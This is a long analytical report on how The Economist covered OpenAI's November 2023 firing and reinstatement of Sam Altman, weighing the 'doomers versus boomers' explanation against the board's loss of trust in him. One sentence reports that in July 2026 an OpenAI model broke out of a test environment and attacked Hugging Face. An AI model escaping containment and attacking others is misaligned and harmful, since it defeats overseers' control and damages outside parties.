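# The Economist's coverage of the November 2023 OpenAI board crisis

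## The five days at OpenAI and what The Economist published about them

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within five days. The Economist, a London-based weekly, followed the crisis in five articles and a podcast episode. Its journalists offered two explanations for the firing: a clash over how fast and how cautiously to develop artificial intelligence (AI), and a loss of trust in Altman. They also concluded that a company's own structure is not enough to police AI and that governments should set the rules.

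OpenAI had an unusual structure. Altman, Elon Musk and a group of Silicon Valley investors and entrepreneurs founded it in 2015 as a non-profit to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or outperforms humans at most intellectual tasks. Its directors' stated duty was to "humanity". In 2019 OpenAI added a for-profit subsidiary to pay for computing power and staff, and Microsoft became its biggest backer. By November 2023 investors were about to buy shares in the business at an $86bn valuation. Yet the non-profit's board still controlled everything, and investors had no seats on it, as The Economist explained in *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* (2023).

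### The firing and the return

Three of the board's six members were co-founders of OpenAI: Altman, the chairman Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The Economist found three directors in the tax filings for 2016 (Altman, Musk and an employee, Chris Clark) and counted eight by 2019. Under the bylaws of January 2016, a majority of directors could add or remove members, so in 2023 four votes were enough, and nobody outside the board could overrule them.

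On Friday November 17th Sutskever and the three independent directors removed Altman as chief executive. In its announcement that day, the board accused him of being "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which it said had hindered its work (OpenAI, 2023). The directors gave no examples. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, and removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on as an employee. Robison (2023) reported in *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO* that Brockman quit within hours. Microsoft, which had put $13bn into OpenAI, learned of the decision minutes before Altman did, and its shares fell 1.7% that day.

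Investors and some employees spent the weekend trying to bring Altman back, but the board refused. Late on Sunday November 19th it replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming service Twitch, again on an interim basis. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, then announced that Altman and a group of colleagues would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team. The Economist covered this announcement in *The Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split* (2023).

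Microsoft's offer gave OpenAI's staff somewhere to go. On Monday November 20th they circulated a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors who were holding out resigned and reversed the firing. By the end of the day 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever, who had voted for the firing three days earlier, was among them. Other companies also wanted to hire OpenAI's staff. In *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*, Jones (2023) described Marc Benioff, the head of the software firm Salesforce, as a leading suitor alongside Nadella. If the board had held its ground, it might have kept control of OpenAI but lost almost all of its employees.

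The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday November 21st. OpenAI announced it on X early the next morning as an "agreement in principle", in a post that Fortune (2023) reproduced. Altman would return as chief executive under a new initial board of three:

- Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chairman;
- Larry Summers, an economist and former US treasury secretary;
- Adam D'Angelo, the only director to keep a seat.

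Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Altman and Brockman did not get their seats back, though Altman had asked for one during the talks, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Larry Summers, who more and more thinks ‘ChatGPT is coming…’* (Confino, 2023). When OpenAI formally announced Altman's return, he and Taylor said that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board and that the new directors would oversee an independent review of what had happened. The directors later gave the review to the law firm WilmerHale.

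### The coverage

The Economist's first article appeared while the outcome was still open, and most of the rest followed within a day or so of the deal. In order, the coverage ran as follows. (Online reposts of several of these articles carry dates in 2025. All five date from November 2023.)

- *The Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split in the tech world*, Business section, November 19th, updated on the 20th. The Economist presented the firing as part of a quarrel between "doomers", its label for people who think unchecked AI threatens humanity's existence and want stricter rules, and "boomers", who play down that threat and want faster development.
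- *Inside OpenAI’s weird governance structure* (2023), Business section, first written around November 21st and rewritten after Altman's return. This was an explainer on who controlled OpenAI and how a board could sack the boss without asking investors.
- *The fallout from the weirdness at OpenAI* (2023), Leaders section, November 22nd. The Economist argued that society cannot leave the policing of AI to corporate structures. The piece ran in the print edition of November 25th under the headline "OpenChaos".
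- *With Sam Altman’s return, a shift in AI from idealism to pragmatism* (2023), Business section, about November 22nd. This was the fullest account of the crisis, with an assessment of what it meant for OpenAI, Microsoft and their competitors.
- *The many contradictions of Sam Altman* (2023), in Schumpeter, the column on global business, about November 22nd. The columnist profiled Altman as an ambitious man whose position on speed and safety was hard to pin down.
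- *Play it again, Sam Altman*, an episode of the Money Talks podcast made after the return, on the consequences for OpenAI and the AI industry.

Only one of these, *The fallout from the weirdness at OpenAI*, is a leader, an unsigned editorial that states The Economist's own view. In a description of its editorial practices archived in 2021, The Economist said that its staff debate the leaders every week in meetings open to the whole editorial department.

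It is less clear whether the three Business articles represent The Economist's position. Like nearly everything the newspaper prints, they carry no bylines, and it describes its stories as mixing news with analysis "incorporating The Economist's perspective". The first article, for instance, ends with the judgment that the meltdown showed how damaging the "culture wars" over AI could be. That is an opinion in the newspaper's voice, but it lacks the formal standing of a leader. It seems fairest to treat such passages as the newspaper's analysis at the time, and the leader as its position.

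The Schumpeter column gives the view of a columnist writing under a pen-name. Here that view was similar to the leader's, since the columnist also preferred that governments, rather than "mercurial tech visionaries", set the tone on AI safety. In the podcast, named people spoke for themselves. Tom Lee-Devlin, Alice Fulwood and Mike Bird hosted the episode, and their guests were two colleagues, Arjun Ramani and Ludwig Siegele, and an outside technology analyst and former venture capitalist, Benedict Evans.

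### How the account changed

The story reversed itself every day or two, so a weekly's coverage was bound to date quickly. The Economist updated its first article on November 20th to include Shear's appointment and Microsoft's offer. The updated version said that the board had "stuck to its guns" and that Altman was on his way to Microsoft, but within two days neither was true. The Nightly, an Australian news site, reprinted the piece as *Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split in the tech world*, with a photo caption about Altman looking forward to his return to OpenAI, though the text still described him as leaving for good.

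In its first article, The Economist treated Microsoft's offer as serious and suggested that Microsoft made it because it was unhappy at learning of the firing so late. In its later article on idealism and pragmatism, it doubted that anyone would ever know whether the plan had been serious, and stressed the bargaining power it gave Altman. It also reported that many employees who had signed the letter threatening to go to Microsoft had said in private that they would rather work elsewhere. The later account is more useful because it explains how a job that Altman never took could help him win back his old one.

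The same article reused the passage on doomers and boomers from three days earlier, with light edits. It now called the events at OpenAI "a dramatic manifestation" of the divide rather than "the most dramatic manifestation yet". The Economist kept its remark that Altman seemed to sympathise with both camps, and added that he now looked "decidedly more boomerish".

A more important change concerns the board's stated reason for acting. Its accusation about Altman's candour was public from the first day, and Robison put it in a headline that afternoon. The Economist's first article omits it, calling the reasons "unclear" and reporting rumours about Altman's side-projects and his haste instead. Both versions of the governance article and the leader also omit it. Only the later Business article and the Schumpeter column mention it.

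The governance article changed the most. The Nightly preserved the early version, which The Economist wrote when the staff letter was out and Altman still had an invitation to run a Microsoft lab. In that version, The Economist named the four directors who had turned on Altman, guessed that their reasons involved new products and too little concern for safety, and recounted the board's history from 2016 onwards. The article ended with the board's "amateurish ousting" of Altman, which had brought on the investor pressure that the structure existed to resist.

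The rewritten version opens much as the early one did, with a remark by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, praising non-profit control a week before the firing. The Economist also kept, almost word for word, the passages on OpenAI's founding, the for-profit subsidiary and its cap on investors' returns, and the six directors and their powers under the bylaws. It cut the statement of which four had turned on Altman, the guess about their motives, the staff letter and the board's history since 2016. It added the new directors and a forecast that six more "heavy-hitters" would join them, including a representative of Microsoft and possibly Altman. In the early version The Economist had written that the structure looked "rather less attractive", and in the rewrite it added that the structure "seems unworkable". It also corrected its description of Toner's research centre as "another non-profit",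 instead placing her at Georgetown University, of which the centre is a part.

The articles differ on small details. The Economist gave the number of staff as 700 in its early governance piece and 770 in the later report. Its first article dated Microsoft's announcement to November 20th, but the leader described Altman as apparently bound for Microsoft on the 19th. Time zones probably explain the difference. The leader's subheading said Altman was "set to return", which fits an agreement in principle, while the Business article said he was already back in his old job on November 21st.

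### The Suleyman disclosure

The rewritten governance article cites two other AI firms, Anthropic and Inflection AI, to show that OpenAI was not alone in its unusual arrangements. Both were public-benefit corporations, for-profit companies that the law requires to weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The rewrite also added a disclosure, in a parenthesis, that Inflection's co-founder, Mustafa Suleyman, was a board member of The Economist's parent company.

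Suleyman, who had co-founded the AI lab DeepMind, had been a non-executive director on The Economist's board since June 2019, according to the newspaper's page about itself. On that page, The Economist also promised to be open about conflicts of interest, saying that a newspaper without bylines has to be "especially beyond reproach". According to the page, the directors manage the business, while separate trustees must approve the editor's appointment and hold shares with rights that protect editorial independence. Suleyman's board seat therefore gave him no formal say over what The Economist wrote about OpenAI.

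Neither the early version nor the other four articles mentioned Inflection or had a disclosure. This is consistent with a practice of disclosing a tie when the company comes up, but that practice is narrow. Inflection worked in the same industry as OpenAI, and The Economist called in the leader for regulation of "companies like Openai", a group that would include Inflection. A reader of the leader had at least as much reason to know about Suleyman as a reader of the explainer.

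The connection has since moved closer to OpenAI, because Suleyman left Inflection to run the AI division of Microsoft, which remains one of OpenAI's largest shareholders. Constellation Research's *Mustafa Suleyman*, a short profile, lists both that job and his seat on The Economist's board. He was still a director of the parent company in October 2025, according to Endole's *Economist Newspaper Limited(The)*, an entry in a database of British companies.

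## The Economist's first explanation: a split between AI "doomers" and "boomers"

The board gave no examples of what Altman had done wrong, so many journalists looked for the reason in Silicon Valley's existing quarrel over AI. In *The Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split*, published two days after the firing, The Economist described this quarrel as a contest between doomers and boomers. It also made the more original claim that each camp's beliefs tended to suit its business interests.

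### What the camps believe

According to The Economist, many doomers draw on effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. Some members have concluded that preventing an AI catastrophe is one of the most important ways to do so. The Economist mentioned only this concern, which makes the movement look narrower than it is. The Economist's example of a doomer was Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI to start Anthropic, a rival maker of AI models.

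The Economist described boomers as believers in effective accelerationism, the view that AI development should speed up without hindrance. It identified Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, as their leader. A month before the firing, Andreessen had published a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which listed "tech ethics" and "risk management" among the slogans of a campaign against technology. The Economist counted Yann LeCun of Meta, the AI researcher Andrew Ng and startups such as Hugging Face and Mistral AI as sympathisers, because all of them had argued for lighter regulation.

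OpenAI, a non-profit with a for-profit arm, straddled the divide, and The Economist thought that pleasing both camps "was always going to be difficult". Altman also straddled it, calling in public for "guardrails" on AI while pushing his company to build more powerful models and launching an app store for customised chatbots.

### The commercial reading

The Economist then suggested that there was "more going on than abstract philosophy". It wrote that doomers tend to be well-funded early leaders with proprietary models, which outsiders can use but not inspect or copy. Boomers are more often smaller firms trying to catch up, and prefer open-source models, which anyone can download and modify.

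The Economist argued that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were ahead in late 2023, and that Microsoft and Amazon had a stake in that lead through their investments. But early leads in technology often do not last, because newcomers can overtake. Strict rules might protect the leaders, so they had a commercial reason to support regulation as well as a fear of AI. The boomers' beliefs and commercial interests both favoured lighter rules. Venture capitalists praised open-source AI as safer because anyone can scrutinise it, but it also gave the startups they backed a cheap way to reach the frontier.

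The Economist supported this with three pieces of evidence, all of them circumstantial:

- In May 2023 some 350 scientists and executives, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a one-line statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. None of the companies that backed it paused work on stronger models.
- In a memo that leaked the same month, Google insiders admitted that open-source models were matching proprietary ones on some tasks at far lower cost. They concluded that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat" against such competitors.
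- President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of models above a certain size to notify the government and share their safety tests. Its broad definition of "dual-use" models, those with both military and civilian purposes, might in time have caught open-source models as well.

The first of these is the most striking, but it does not show that the signatories were insincere. The Economist gave another explanation in July 2025, in *AI labs’ all-or-nothing race leaves no time to fuss about safety* (2025), which is that each lab sees no point in stopping because it believes its competitors would press on. A frightened executive would therefore behave the same way as a cynical one. The memo shows that some people at Google worried about open-source rivals, but it does not show that Google asked for regulation to hold them back. The executive order's size-based threshold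 would have applied first to the largest developers, though they could also best afford the paperwork.

The Economist admitted two exceptions. Meta was a rich technology giant, but it had released its Llama model openly and so become "an unexpected champion of startups". Apple said almost nothing about AI and avoided the term. Other cases did not fit the split either. Andreessen Horowitz was one of the most powerful investors in Silicon Valley and, according to Fortune, had a stake in OpenAI, so the leading boomer stood to profit from a company in the doomers' commercial group. Elon Musk, whom Fortune placed at the head of the doomers, was trying to catch up, and launched his chatbot, Grok, months after calling for a moratorium on such work.

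Read (2023), in his newsletter on technology and culture, shared the suspicion behind The Economist's commercial reading. He argued that talk of extinction had been useful to executives because it made their products sound powerful, helped them recruit worried researchers, drew attention away from present harms and let them press for rules that protect incumbents. He expected them to talk about extinction less now that such talk had threatened investors' returns.

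The line between open and proprietary AI has also lasted. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, one of the startups on The Economist's list of boomers. Yu Yang (2026) reported in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*, on the Chinese site Huxiu, that Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies responded by forming an alliance to share open-source safety tools. The three early leaders, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, did not join, as the commercial reading would predict, but Microsoft had moved to the open side.

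This does little to explain the firing, because Altman and the directors who sacked him oversaw the same company, with the same competitors and proprietary models. OpenAI was a doomer firm by the commercial test, and Altman had asked Congress to regulate AI, yet his offence by the philosophical test was to behave like a boomer. The Economist addressed this only by saying that he seemed to sympathise with both groups.

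### Did the split cause the firing?

The Economist called the firing a manifestation of the split between doomers and boomers while admitting that it did not know the board's reasons. Of the rumours it reported, only the one about Altman's haste relates to that split. The Economist did not name the four directors who had voted against him or say what they believed. Its only other evidence was OpenAI's structure, which shows that a clash between safety and profit could happen there but not that one had.

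Other publications had better evidence of a split. A newspaper account reposted by Today in the Markets said that two of the four, Toner and McCauley, had connections to effective altruism. Goudarzi (2023), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *A tale of two camps*, quoted a report in The Atlantic by Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel, who called the firing the culmination of a power struggle between "two ideological extremes" within OpenAI. She also cited a New York Times report that Sutskever was growing alarmed about the technology. By about November 22nd The Economist had similar details of its own, including a research breakthrough that had "spooked" Sutskever. It nevertheless made a weaker claim than before, calling the disagreement over speed and safety "one factor that may have influenced the decision".

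There is also evidence against the doomer-boomer explanation. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for the last days of the crisis, said publicly that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. He later added that he saw no significant difference between Altman's views and the board's on how soon powerful AI would arrive or how dangerous it would be. Bret Taylor, the new chairman, said the WilmerHale review had also ruled out concerns about safety or the pace of development as the basis for the decision. Neither man was on the board that voted, and Shear's denial of a "specific" disagreement leaves room for a more general one. Directors who worry about catastrophe may also be quicker to sack a chief executive they distrust. But the claim that the two camps clashed in OpenAI's boardroom went beyond what The Economist knew on November 19th, and later testimony has not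 strengthened it.

### What other writers made of the two camps

A day before The Economist, Fortune had mentioned a "schism between 'accelerationists' and the 'doomers'" as one early theory of the firing. Crikey, an Australian news site, attributed the theory's spread to the lack of information, writing that commentators had "jemmied" the firing into the fight between technology's optimists and its doomers.

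Later retellings dropped some of The Economist's qualifications. The Economist had described Microsoft as worried about safety but "not as doomery", and had mentioned Amazon only as an investor in Anthropic. *Altman Dismissal Crisis as Result of Culture War*, The Asia Business Daily's summary for South Korean readers, places both companies in the doomer camp and attributes that classification to The Economist.

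In *A.I. Belongs to the Capitalists Now*, written just after Altman's return, New York Times technology columnist Kevin Roose described a similar fight between people who see AI as a profitable new tool and people who see it as something like an alien life form. "Team Capitalism won," he wrote. "Team Leviathan lost." His version has an advantage over The Economist's because it depends mostly on the outcome rather than on the directors' motives. Three people who had thought for years about the dangers of AI had left the board, and two with long experience of business and government had joined it. Mathew Ingram reached much the same verdict in CJR's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023), but he pointed out that Altman and Brockman had lost their board seats and that the new board had agreed to investigate the firing.

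Gina Helfrich, who works on technology ethics at the University of Edinburgh, raised a different objection. In a commentary first published in The Scotsman on November 22nd 2023, she called the division into two camps overly simple and argued that both wrongly believe that AGI is close. She held a third view, that AI can be useful and that regulators should concentrate on harms it already causes, such as biased outputs, psychological damage to the gig workers who screen its material, and heavy use of water and energy. The Economist's split leaves out people who want strict rules but consider extinction a distraction. The rapid progress of AI since 2023 has weakened her argument about AGI, but not her point that people want AI regulated for different reasons.

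Yglesias (2024), in *What the AI debate is really about*, objected to the labels for a different reason. He wrote that few people who raise safety concerns think humanity is doomed, and that nobody calls a supporter of rules for power stations an "electricity doomer". The Economist's definition was milder than its label. It covered anyone who thought that *unchecked* AI threatened humanity, which could include people who were quite optimistic about AI under good rules.

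### The forecasts, three years on

In *With Sam Altman's return*, The Economist focused more on what would happen next. It wrote that the doomers were "on the back foot" and that the industry was moving from academic idealism to commercial pragmatism. It hedged most of its forecasts with "may" or "likely", but they can still be checked against later events.

**A more business-minded board.** The Economist expected Taylor and Summers to be more receptive than Toner and McCauley to Altman's "empire-building ambitions", but noted that their views on AI safety were unknown. Summers had advised Andreessen Horowitz since 2011, Fortune reported. In May 2024, weeks after dismantling a team that worked on AI safety, Altman said he would lead a new safety committee (Morris, 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*). He left it less than four months later, in September, when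 the committee came under independent leadership and gained the power to delay launches (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*). OpenAI did become more commercial. By June 2024, The Economist judged that it was concentrating increasingly on selling products rather than on fundamental research (*A new lab and a new paper reignite an old AI debate*, 2024), and in 2025 its for-profit arm became a public-benefit corporation. The forecast was broadly right, though the new directors did not simply defer to Altman on safety.

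The Economist wrote that work on GPT-5, OpenAI's next big model, would "now probably go full speed ahead". OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than 20 months later, so any reader who took the forecast to mean that the model was close was wrong. But the delay does not prove that OpenAI's researchers slowed down, because the company launched several other models in the meantime.

The prediction of **more sway for Microsoft** failed, although the company made a great deal of money. It received only a non-voting observer seat on the board, which it gave up in July 2024 amid growing antitrust scrutiny (Chan, 2024, *Microsoft resigns from OpenAI board as antitrust scrutiny intensifies*). Under an agreement of October 2025, Microsoft held roughly 27% of the restructured business and lost its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, though OpenAI promised to buy another $250bn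 of its cloud services (Microsoft, 2025). In April 2026 OpenAI announced that Microsoft's licence to its technology would no longer be exclusive and that OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud provider. Amazon had agreed in February to invest up to $50bn in OpenAI (The Next Web, *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*). By June Microsoft was building its own frontier models (Sweezy, 2026, *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*). OpenAI still brought Microsoft $10bn of revenue in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total, according to its quarterly filing (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*).

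The Economist forecast more competition for OpenAI, which it called the "undisputed leader" in November 2023. At the time, four-fifths of software developers in one survey said they used OpenAI's models more often than its rivals', and the company's revenue was running at $1.3bn a year. But more than 100 of its customers had contacted Anthropic during the crisis, and The Economist expected them to divide their business among several suppliers. In the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic's sales passed OpenAI's for the first time, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026). By the end of October Anthropic's revenue was running at about $81bn a year, against roughly $70bn for OpenAI in an estimate by Parekh (2026), a technology newsletter writer who valued each company at more than $1trn. This forecast was the best of The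 Economist's predictions, although it is hard to say how much the crisis contributed to the change. Parekh also called the frontier a "two-horse race", which is less choice than The Economist had hoped for.

The Economist warned that Sutskever might leave OpenAI if he and Altman did not reconcile. He left in May 2024 and a month later launched Safe Superintelligence, a startup that aims to build superhuman AI without selling other products first. In July 2026 Nvidia agreed to invest $5bn in it, according to Yu. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that by August the startup had raised $7bn in all and was rumoured to be close to showing its first product.

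Under The Economist's first definition of doomers, as people who wanted AI developed more cautiously, they continued to lose influence for at least the next 20 months. In July 2025 The Economist described labs that were speeding up despite their fears, and reported that the American and British governments had dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes after J.D. Vance, America's vice-president, mocked "hand-wringing about safety". But under its other definition, which treated the doomers as businesses, they did very well. Anthropic, whose co-founder The Economist had chosen in 2023 as its example of a doomer, overtook OpenAI.

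## The rival explanation: whether the board could trust Sam Altman

The board said it fired Altman because he had not been candid with it. The Economist reported this charge in *With Sam Altman's return* and listed several possible reasons behind the decision: a research advance that had alarmed Ilya Sutskever, a critical paper by Helen Toner, Altman's reported attempt to remove her from the board, and his plans for a chip company.

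### The reasons reported at the time

The research advance was the most dramatic of these and now looks the weakest. Insiders had told The Economist that OpenAI's models could get better at solving problems without additional data. Fortune (2024) reported that in May 2024 Toner denied that a technical advance had frightened the directors and blamed years of dishonesty by Altman. In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever said that for at least a year he had considered removing Altman, which makes a sudden fright an unlikely cause. Extracts appear in *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*.

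Toner's academic paper set out what she saw as flaws in OpenAI's approach to safety. The Economist repeated a New York Times report that Altman, worried about bad press, had then moved to oust her. Toner has said that the paper mattered much less than what followed, when Altman allegedly lied to other directors to get rid of her. Sutskever said in his deposition that he thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish such an article, and that he had discussed her removal with Altman and at one point supported it. Altman was therefore not alone in wanting her to go, and the charge against him depends on how he tried to remove her.

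Altman had gone to the Persian Gulf to seek billions in Saudi money for the chip venture. The Economist mentioned "concerns" about this and his other side-projects but did not explain the concerns. A chief executive's outside business can distract him or create a conflict of interest, and he may also hide it from his board. Only hiding it is a matter of candour, and in November 2023 The Economist had no evidence that Altman had done so.

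In *The many contradictions of Sam Altman*, The Economist's Schumpeter columnist wrote that the specific reasons for Altman's firing remained unclear, but that his "unbridled ambition" might well have played a role. The columnist compared him with Steve Jobs, Elon Musk and Jack Dorsey, whose colleagues had also thrown them out of companies they had helped to create. Altman had devised OpenAI's structure and defended it. In March 2023 he told an interviewer that he was "a little afraid" of putting the technology in the hands of a company seeking unlimited value. Yet he also seemed to chafe against the structure, and was looking for investors in AI devices and chips that could be hugely lucrative.

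The column is perceptive about Altman's character but offers little evidence about the firing. Being ambitious doesn't make Altman dishonest, and the columnist mentioned the charge that he lacked candour without examining it. The columnist's statement that Altman owned no shares in OpenAI also needs qualifying. According to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), he confirmed in court that year that he had an indirect interest through Y Combinator, the startup incubator he used to run.

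### The former directors and their successors

Two of the directors who fired Altman made their case six months later in By Invitation, The Economist's section for outside authors, whose views are their own. In *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, published on May 26th, Toner and McCauley (2024) wrote that they had joined the board "cautiously optimistic" about OpenAI's experiment in governing itself, but now thought the experiment had failed.

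They stood by their decision to remove Altman. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI board member gives her reasons for Sam Altman's short-lived dismissal* (2024) quotes their central charge, that his "long-standing patterns of behaviour" had undermined the board's oversight of "key decisions and internal safety protocols". They added that senior managers had told the board about a "toxic culture of lying" and conduct that could count as psychological abuse.

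The former board members concluded from this that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and that governments must regulate, much as The Economist had argued in its leader. Business Insider's *Former OpenAI board members say the company can't be trusted* (2024) reports that they also warned against rules that would burden smaller companies or shield early leaders from competition. This warning was close to The Economist's suspicion about why the leading labs favoured regulation.

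The article combines an argument about Altman's honesty with one about profit incentives, and the two need different evidence. If Altman misled his directors, that shows a problem with one chief executive, and a charity could have the same problem. Better evidence about profit incentives came after the firing, when investors with a great deal at stake and employees about to sell shares pressed for his return.

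Toner gave examples in a podcast that same week. She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reported that she repeated this claim in her trial testimony. She also accused Altman of giving the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety procedures and of misleading it about his financial interests in the company.

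Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, members of the new board, replied in The Economist on May 30th. They rejected the former directors' account and cited the WilmerHale review, in which lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and read more than 30,000 documents. They said that Toner and McCauley had given the review ample input, and that it had rejected the idea that any safety concern required replacing Altman. They also pointed out that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had been available for more than eight months. They said they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact. Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024) put "highly forthcoming" in its headline.

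Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, thought this answered the wrong charge. In *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, he pointed out that the old board had accused Altman of a lack of candour and had never said it acted because of an immediate safety problem. Taylor and Summers did not discuss candour or mention WilmerHale's finding about a breakdown in trust.

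Marcus was right about that omission, and Altman's openness with a new board is little evidence of how he had treated the old one. But Taylor and Summers had some reason to discuss safety, because Toner and McCauley had brought up safety protocols and many people, including journalists at The Economist, had explained the firing as a dispute about AI risk. Marcus also wrote that safety could become a serious issue if Altman was untrustworthy.

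### What the WilmerHale review settles

A special committee of the new board, chaired by Taylor and Summers, hired WilmerHale in December 2023 to review the firing and announced the results on March 8th 2024. According to OpenAI, the lawyers found that the firing "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". They also ruled out the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, and its statements to investors, customers and business partners as causes. They attributed the firing to a "breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust" between Altman and the board.

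WilmerHale's review counts heavily against a pure safety explanation. The firm interviewed members of the old board and had access to records that no journalist had seen in November 2023. It concluded that the board's announcement of November 17th had accurately described its reasons, which means the directors were not using their complaint about Altman's candour as cover for a quarrel about the speed of AI development.

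The finding is compatible with Toner and McCauley's complaint. A director who doubts what the chief executive tells her about safety checks has lost trust in him, even if she does not object to a particular product. But the finding does not prove that Altman lied. Trust can break down because one side is dishonest or because the other is too suspicious, and the published text does not say which happened.

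WilmerHale found that the board had acted within its "broad discretion" in sacking Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had moved quickly, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and that they had not expected their decision to destabilise the company.

OpenAI published only a summary of six short paragraphs, two of which contain the findings. The summary included no examples of Altman's conduct, no interviews and no documents. The special committee issued it while recommending that the board endorse Altman's return, and the public cannot check the committee's account of WilmerHale's conclusions against the evidence. According to The Decoder, Toner and McCauley complained that OpenAI had not shared a report inside or outside the company. Sutskever said in his deposition that the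 lawyers had interviewed him. He said he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence, but that he had been too far removed from the investigation to judge it.

### The Economist's review of two books

The Economist returned to the subject in May 2025 with *OpenAI's Sam Altman is a visionary with a trustworthiness problem*, a review of Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* and Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*. Hagey had interviewed Altman and many people close to him, while OpenAI had kept Hao at arm's length. The books differed in their sympathies but gave similar accounts of the firing. According to the review, Altman's lieutenants and the board had lost trust in him because he told them conflicting stories. The review said he had also failed to give them straight answers about his and OpenAI's investments. This complaint about disclosure makes the side-projects that The Economist had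 mentioned in 2023 more relevant to the board's charge.

The reviewer also described earlier complaints. At Loopt, Altman's first startup, colleagues twice tried to persuade the board to sack him because he pursued his own ideas without telling them. At Y Combinator, the reviewer wrote, co-founder Jessica Livingston fired him after he spent too much time on OpenAI. Her co-founder Paul Graham told the Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that "fired" was the wrong word, and has said Altman agreed to leave when asked to choose between the two jobs.

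The Economist concluded from both books that Hao's concerns about Altman "seem valid", although it thought she went too far in comparing AI labs to colonial empires. It argued that a chief executive who does not seem fully trustworthy is a problem at any company, especially one building such powerful technology. This judgment on Altman was much clearer than any The Economist had published during the crisis.

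The Economist still held to its first explanation, a struggle between doomers and boomers. Its reviewer wrote that this struggle lay beneath both the firing and the earlier departure of the researchers who founded Anthropic. But the definition had changed, and the boomers' main worry was now that China might win the race to develop AI. The reviewer also discussed Hao's point that the two camps are "two sides of the same coin", since both want to build superhuman AI. If so, the split explains less about why OpenAI's directors fired Altman.

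### The evidence under oath

The best evidence about the directors' motives comes from Musk's lawsuit, in which he accused Altman and Greg Brockman of betraying OpenAI's non-profit mission. Musk's lawyers used the firing to attack Altman's honesty.

Sutskever had written a 52-page memo for the three independent directors, most likely at Adam D'Angelo's request. It began with the claim that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying" and set his executives against one another. Sutskever thought the right response was "termination". He did not send the memo to Altman, because he expected Altman to find a way to make the discussions disappear. For a long time, Sutskever said, Altman had too many friends on the board for his removal to be feasible, but several directors then left in quick succession, which made the firing possible.

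Sutskever confirmed the main points at the trial in May 2026, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Other witnesses gave similar accounts:

- Toner said that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, reported.
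- McCauley had "real doubts" about whether the directors could trust what Altman told them, and said that they had heard of others copying his dishonesty, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).
- Mira Murati, the former technology chief, complained of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", in testimony quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

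These accounts are less independent than they look. Murati supplied most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo and many of his stories, including one that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever why he had not checked the stories with the people involved, he said it had not occurred to him. He now regards secondhand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation". He also called the board's process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. This supports WilmerHale's criticism that the directors had acted without a full inquiry.

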